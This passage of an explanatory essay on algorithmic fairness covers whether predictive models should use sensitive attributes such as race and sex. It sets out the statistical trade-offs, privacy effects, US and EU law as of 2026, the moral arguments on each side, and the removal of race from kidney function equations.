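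A developer can rarely check whether including the attribute makes things worse, because the true outcome is missing from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, but they had to simulate who reoffended. Whether the model should include neighbourhood depended on how strongly they assumed it affected offending.

The attribute can also help to correct the bias. A developer who knows the two arrest rates can divide A's prediction by 0.8 and B's by 0.5 to recover the true risks of 40% and 50%. A blind model can correct the groups separately only by guessing each person's group. But the arrest rates are rarely known, and wrong ones would introduce a new bias. The corrected model would also score worse on a benchmark based on recorded arrests, since its predictions are further from them.

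### Missing, misreported and outdated attributes

A model can learn an association between a missing value and the outcome that does not hold in other settings. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes models that predict complications of childbirth. Patients with no recorded ethnicity got the lowest predicted risk, and the researchers could not explain why. If a hospital using such a model stopped recording ethnicity, its patients' predicted risk would fall even if their health had not changed.

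Coarse categories cause a different problem by combining groups whose risks may differ. In the same study, the predicted risk of severe maternal complications was highest for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for those of multiple races, although the uncertainty ranges of some categories overlapped. A form with only the categories "white", "black" and "other", like those in the kidney study, would hide this difference.

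People may also have reason to misreport s. In the kidney study, the error for men recorded as "other" would have fallen by 5.6 points if they had reported any other race. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people who want accurate predictions will report truthfully if the model satisfies rationality and envy-freeness. This argument fits medicine better than lending, since a loan applicant usually wants acceptance more than accuracy. In the earlier worked example, the rule with equal acceptance rates refuses twenty members of A with a 0.6 chance of success but would accept them as members of B. If all twenty claimed to belong to B, the rule would accept 70% of A's members and 50% of B's.

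Group-specific thresholds can also become outdated. Suppose B's chances of success improve until they match A's, but the decision maker keeps the old thresholds. The rule then accepts 75% of B and 50% of A, a gap of 25 points, even though no correction is needed anymore. A blind rule has the same weakness. With a proxy that is right for 80% of people, the best such rule would accept 61% of B and 34% of A, a gap of 27 points. In both cases, the decision maker needs records of s to notice the change.

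### Privacy

A model that takes the sensitive attribute as an input can reveal that attribute for people in its training data. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a support vector machine, which stores some of its training records. If race is a feature, anyone who obtains the model can read the race of the people in those records.

*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise during training. Here, it requires that changing one person's recorded s barely alter the probability of any result. The company may still infer race from postal codes, but it learns little more about a particular person than if that person had withheld the information.

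Under this requirement, access to s at prediction time can help. One of Jagielski and colleagues' algorithms trains blind models for equalized odds and has a setting B. The bound on its extra error is proportional to B, while the bound on its disparity includes the term 1/B, so doubling B halves that term but doubles the error bound. This trade-off essentially disappears if the model can use s when it predicts. The researchers prove this only for equal false positive rates, and only if the available models include rules that decide by group membership alone.

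They also show that forbidding s can make it harder to estimate the lowest error a fair model could achieve. The required noise depends on how much one person's record can change the answer, which can be much more for blind models. This fits Hou and Zhang's result that closing the equal-opportunity gap can reduce accuracy far more without s. When parity greatly reduces accuracy, moving one person from one group to the other can noticeably change the lowest achievable error.

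Fairness constraints themselves can reduce privacy for people in small groups. Chang and Shokri simulated an attacker who uses a model's errors to guess whether a given person was in the training data. For the smallest subgroup in their artificial data, the constraint raised the attacker's accuracy from 61.8% to 69.2%, where random guessing would score 50%. The attacker's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point for the other three subgroups. For one person, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly rose from 63% to 93%.

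Jagielski and colleagues protect the value of s, whereas Chang and Shokri study an attacker who tries to learn whether someone's record was used to train the model. The risk from this attacker came from forcing the model to fit a tiny subgroup, so it is a reason for caution about the constraint whether or not the model receives s. Noise that protects only s would not necessarily prevent it. An aware model raises a separate privacy problem because every new person must disclose the attribute. If only a regulator holds data on race, Jagielski and colleagues consider it feasible to train a model once with encrypted data, but probably not to consult the regulator for every decision.

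### The case for leaving the attribute out

Leaving out a sensitive attribute is easiest to defend when the model has no fairness constraint and its labels exaggerate the difference between groups. Including the attribute may then make the model worse at predicting the true outcome and widen the disparity. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that developers should avoid asking for an attribute that brings no demonstrable gain, especially when disclosing it could hurt someone, as with HIV status. Under a fairness constraint, the case for leaving the attribute out depends on how much accuracy the model loses without it, which can be almost none, as on the Adult dataset.

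Even without a constraint, leaving out the attribute may not reduce disparity. *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models* (2020) found that differences between groups persisted or grew when the researchers trained models without sex. Other features still revealed it, such as gynaecological surgery and ideal body weight, which doctors calculate from height and sex. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticize the idea that decision makers should ignore race because a just society would. They argue that in a society that has already treated people differently by race, ignoring it can block remedies without bringing a just society any closer.

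Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, go further and recommend training on all relevant variables, including sensitive ones. They note that removing variables can make a model less fair, equally fair or fairer, and conclude that the full model is usually preferable because it is at least as fair in two of these three cases. But the three cases may not be equally common. In Donini and colleagues' unconstrained kernel models, removing s made the model fairer, lowering the DEO, on four of five datasets.

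For that case, they propose keeping the full model but using the reduced model's predictions for people whom the reduced model treats more fairly. This adds little squared error if few people are affected. However, group measures such as equal opportunity depend on the decisions made about everyone, so a developer cannot always identify whose predictions to replace. The paper reports no experiments testing the proposal.

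Danesi and colleagues also suggest checking whether s matters by copying one randomly chosen person's record 100,000 times, varying only s, and seeing whether the predictions change. If s has two values, the copies contain only two different records. A model can also ignore s for one person and rely on it for another, so a useful check would change s in many people's records.

*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* suggests a compromise for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. The developer includes race in training, so that other features are less likely to absorb its effect, and then sets race's contribution to zero before using the model. In a model trained under a fairness constraint, this would undo the reduction in disparity. In the earlier bank example, a weight of −16 on s cancelled men's advantage in income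 and years in work, so setting it to zero would restore the full 16-point gap in average scores.

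## Is it lawful and right to use the attribute at prediction time?

Using the sensitive attribute at prediction time is often the most accurate way to satisfy a fairness constraint, but it is usually illegal in lending and hiring. US law bars a bank from scoring applicants by sex, and an employer from setting different test cut-offs for women and men, even to help the disadvantaged group. European law is mostly the same. Both are more permissive about using the attribute to measure disparity, and the law on using it in training is less settled.

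### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, *disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy, such as Lipton and colleagues' example of literacy tests for voters. *Disparate impact* is unjustified harm to one group from a practice that looks neutral. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a diploma or a passing score on general tests. According to FindLaw's case summary, these requirements were not meant to measure whether someone could learn a particular job.

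Computer scientists adapted the legal terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" to name properties they can calculate. Lipton and colleagues define *treatment parity* as the model not receiving the sensitive attribute, and *impact parity* as equality in outcomes, such as equal acceptance rates. Neither property determines whether using a model is lawful. A model that does not receive race has treatment parity, but it would still be disparate treatment if its developer chose postal code as an input in order to exclude black applicants. Unequal acceptance rates can be lawful if an employer shows that its practice is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the claimant identifies a suitable alternative that does less harm.

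At that last step, a claimant could train a constrained blind model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap, and offer it as the alternative. An aware model would not qualify if the employer could not lawfully adopt it. The accuracy lost by withholding s therefore makes some disparate-impact claims harder to win.

### Which uses are allowed

In December 2026, the rules for sex and race are roughly as follows:

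| Use | US lending | US hiring | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Allowed, but lenders can collect the data only in some cases | Allowed | Allowed; data on race need a special legal ground |
| Constraint in training | Unsettled | Unsettled | Data on race allowed for correcting bias in high-risk systems |
| Model input | Barred | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Generally barred |
| Group-specific threshold | Barred | Expressly barred for tests | Generally barred |
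| Inferred attribute | Barred as an intentional proxy | Barred as an intentional proxy | Probably treated like the true attribute |

### Inputs and thresholds in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, and issued a revised version in April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Its commentary allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as older applicants do not lose points for it, but states that "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." In the United States, the bank in the earlier examples therefore could not lawfully give its model the applicant's sex, regardless of which sex benefited.

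The Act does allow *special purpose credit programs* for people who would be denied credit under ordinary lending standards. Commercial lenders could once limit such a program to women or to members of one race, but the CFPB has now barred them from using race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility. The bar does not cover programs run by nonprofit organizations or authorized by law.

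The main statute for employment is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A 1991 amendment bars employers from adjusting scores on an employment test, setting different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, 2011).

Congress was reacting to a practice much like the fair regression formula described earlier. In the 1980s, public employment offices converted job seekers' aptitude scores into percentiles within their own racial group. *Issues in Equity and Law* discusses how the Labor Department and the Justice Department reached opposite conclusions about whether such adjustments were lawful and fair.

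The ban on adjusting test scores by group has no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. If a test understated how well women would later perform, adding points to women's scores would correct an error but would still adjust scores by sex. Building the adjustment into the model would hardly help, since a group intercept is equivalent to a separate cut-off for each group. Courts could disagree about whether every hiring model is a "test", but Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment would still apply. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans that favoured underrepresented groups, but those rulings are weak support for adjusting an automated score by group, especially after the Court's more recent decisions.

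### Constraints and proxies in the United States

A blind model trained under a constraint is harder to classify as lawful or unlawful. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned New Haven's decision to discard the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment. Fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit could excuse the decision only if the city had strong evidence that it would have lost.

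The majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This passage supports the earlier argument that a constrained blind model is like a test designed fairly in advance. The comparison is imperfect because the developer looks at past applicants' results by group and changes the weights until the gap closes. Retraining a deployed model because too few women passed last month would look more like what New Haven did.

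*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) struck down admissions policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that counted race in favour of some applicants. The ruling rests on the Constitution's equal protection clause and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money, so it does not directly govern private lenders and employers. Chief Justice Roberts warned universities against doing indirectly what they could not do directly, and that warning could also be used to argue against proxies. But a month earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, even though the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in 2024.

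The new commentary to Regulation B contains the most troubling text for lenders. It makes neutral criteria unlawful if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. The best blind rule under demographic parity could fit that description, even though its purpose is to help, because it sets cut-offs according to the group each applicant appears to belong to. A lender would have a better defence if every feature helped to predict repayment and the constraint changed the weights only slightly. A model that substituted an estimate of race or sex for the attribute itself would be much harder to defend.

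Regulation B also restricts when lenders may ask about race or sex, though it lets them ask in order to test their own compliance. They may not consider information collected for that purpose when they evaluate creditworthiness. The bank could use such data to audit its model, but using them to choose the model's weights would be risky.

Lenders without such records often infer race from names and addresses for their audits. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that this was lawful. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, so it has neither endorsed nor banned the practice.

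### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's rule applies this policy to credit. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but, unlike Title VII, doesn't mention the effects of a practice. Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s cited *Griggs* as a guide to the Act, and that regulators and several courts accepted disparate-impact claims for decades. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims.

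The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs had challenged it in May (NFHA, 2026) but, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, did not ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds. Written arguments will continue into January 2027.

In June 2026, the Justice Department said it considered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate-impact guidelines for employment unconstitutional. Under its opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, while a claimant must prove that the practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparity. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a statute. Employees can still sue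 under Title VII, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that state-law claims also survive. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Education Department will treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department made a comparable change for organizations that receive its funds, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The housing department proposed removing its own rule in January 2026. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*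 explains that this would leave the Fair Housing Act's protections in place but make them harder to enforce. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under that Act because the Supreme Court recognized such claims in 2015.

None of these changes makes aware models lawful. The ban on disparate treatment remains, and one of the government's main arguments is that disparate-impact liability pushes companies to consider race and sex. The changes do, however, weaken the legal incentive to impose a fairness constraint. A lender that worries only about federal regulators may now see an unconstrained blind model as the safest choice, however large a disparity it produces.

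Auditing may also become less common. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports on sex, race and ethnicity that large employers have filed since 1966. Employers could still keep such records, but outsiders would have less data to compare them with.

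### Processing data and deciding by it in the European Union

For a European bank, whether it may hold data on an attribute and whether it may base decisions on that data are separate questions. The first question falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so the bank can process them on ordinary legal grounds. Article 22 also limits fully automated decisions based on special categories.

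Inferring the attribute may not avoid these limits. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, counts as special-category data. By the same reasoning, a plug-in estimate of ethnic origin probably counts too.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows developers of "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools, to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to this data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

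These conditions suit an audit or a constraint in training, but not a group-specific threshold, which requires every new applicant's attribute for as long as the system is in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to move this permission into a new article and extend it to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The proposal covers processing the data to correct bias and would not authorize anyone to accept or refuse people by ethnic origin.

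Equality law governs the decision itself. A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services generally forbade insurers to charge women and men different prices, but let member states keep an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining risk factor. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exception, effective December 2012. Insurers may therefore not charge an individual more because of sex, even if sex predicts accidents or life expectancy.

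The Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow insurers to use features correlated with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, insurers may use engine size even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. A constraint that gave engine size extra weight because it reveals sex would be harder to justify on this basis.

*Test-Achats* concerned the use of sex to improve accuracy, not to reduce a disparity. The directive separately allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. A bank that wanted a lower cut-off for women for fairness reasons would probably need national law to authorize it.

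### Is deciding by group membership wrong in itself?

The moral case against aware models is clearest from the position of the people they refuse. In the worked example, the most accurate rule with equal acceptance rates refuses twenty members of group A with a 0.6 chance of success and accepts ten members of group B with a 0.2 chance. Each of the twenty could say they would have been accepted if they had belonged to B. They did not cause the original gap, and equal acceptance rates do not help them. On this view, a decision should depend on a person's own record, even if the attribute is used for a good purpose. Roberts expressed this view in the Harvard case, writing, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it."

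One reply is that every prediction judges people by the groups they belong to. A bank that refuses someone for a short work history is relying on how other people with short work histories behaved. Those who object to using race and sex therefore have to explain why these attributes are different. One reason is that institutions have long used them to exclude people. The fact that people do not choose their race or sex is a weaker reason, because they do not choose their age or their parents' wealth either.

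The history of racial exclusion can also support using the attribute. If race deserves special caution because it was used to exclude people, using it to undo that exclusion may be morally different. Justice Blackmun defended this position in a 1978 case on university admissions: "In order to get beyond racism, we must first take account of race." Opponents doubt that institutions can reliably tell helpful classifications from harmful ones, and worry that continued use entrenches racial categories. The two sides disagree about whether discrimination is wrong because it classifies people or because it keeps a group in a lower position, and measuring accuracy or disparity cannot settle that disagreement.

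Some opponents of the CFPB's rule argued that credit differs from college admissions because borrowers do not compete for a fixed number of places. This difference weakens the refused applicants' complaint only if the lender closes the gap by accepting more people. In the worked example, the lender could keep every acceptance in A and accept thirty, instead of ten, of the members of B who have a 0.2 chance of success. Accuracy would be 67% instead of 71%. If success means repaying a loan, 24 of those thirty borrowers would be expected to default, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal.

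Another argument for aware models is that outsiders can scrutinize them more easily. Anyone can see two thresholds and ask why they differ and who gains. A constrained blind model can produce a similar preference through small changes to the weights on dozens of features, which are harder to notice. But transparency does not make a preference fair, and someone who objects to group-specific thresholds could accept this argument and conclude that constrained blind models are wrong too.

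A ban on inputs is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can quickly check a list of features. If developers could use race openly, the regulator would have to verify that each model used it to reduce disadvantage rather than exploit it. But developers can still use proxies under a ban, so the regulator would also need to measure each model's results.

### When parity leaves the injustice in place

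Fazelpour and Lipton object to defining fairness as parity and then adjusting a model until it satisfies the definition. Most fairness metrics only compare groups. A judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case, treats all groups equally but wrongs many defendants. The metrics also cover only the groups the developer chose to compare. An employer could satisfy them all while marking people down for their height or weight in a job where neither matters.

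Their deeper criticism is that one cannot tell from a metric why a gap exists or who should repair it. Suppose women get lower scores in a promotion model because their managers underrate them. A lower threshold for women would raise their promotion rate, but the managers would still underrate them, and those ratings might also determine their pay. If the gap came from unequal access to training, the employer would need a different remedy. The same threshold would close the gap in both cases, so parity does not show that the employer dealt with the cause.

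This objection applies to constrained models whether or not they use s as an input. Adjusting a model may still be useful, because a bank can change its lending rule even though it cannot reform the labour market that produced its applicants' incomes. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats ideals of justice as hypotheses about how to solve a problem. A bank that took this approach would track whether the loans it made under the new rule helped the borrowers.

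### Race in kidney formulas

Whether it is right to use a sensitive attribute depends heavily on what the prediction is for, as an example from medicine shows. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for black patients, because black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The developers included race to improve accuracy, without a fairness constraint.

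A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients can generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If the equation gave a white patient an estimate of 18, it gave a black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex about 20.9, so only the white patient could start accumulating time. The multiplier could help black patients in other decisions. Doctors reduce or avoid some drugs when kidney function is low, so an estimate that was too low could deny a patient an effective dose.

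In 2021 two US kidney organizations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the old and new equations with direct measurements. The old equation, which included race, overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in black participants and 0.5 in others. The new equation underestimated it by 3.6 units in black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race widened the difference in error between the groups from 3.2 units to 7.5.

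A developer who cared only about equal errors would have kept race in the kidney function equation. Race was removed partly because the new equation errs in a direction that lets black patients with failing kidneys qualify sooner for specialist care and transplants. There were also doubts about race as a medical variable, since it is a social category that groups together people with very different ancestry. The new equation still includes sex, which has drawn far less objection. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups, which left much less reason to use race.

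Dropping race from the equation did not restore the waiting time that black patients had already lost. Since 2023, the US transplant network has required hospitals to identify these patients and give them the waiting time they would have had under a race-free equation. Hospitals have to look up each patient's race to do this. Unlike a general parity target, this remedy corrects a known error and restores only the time each patient lost because of it.
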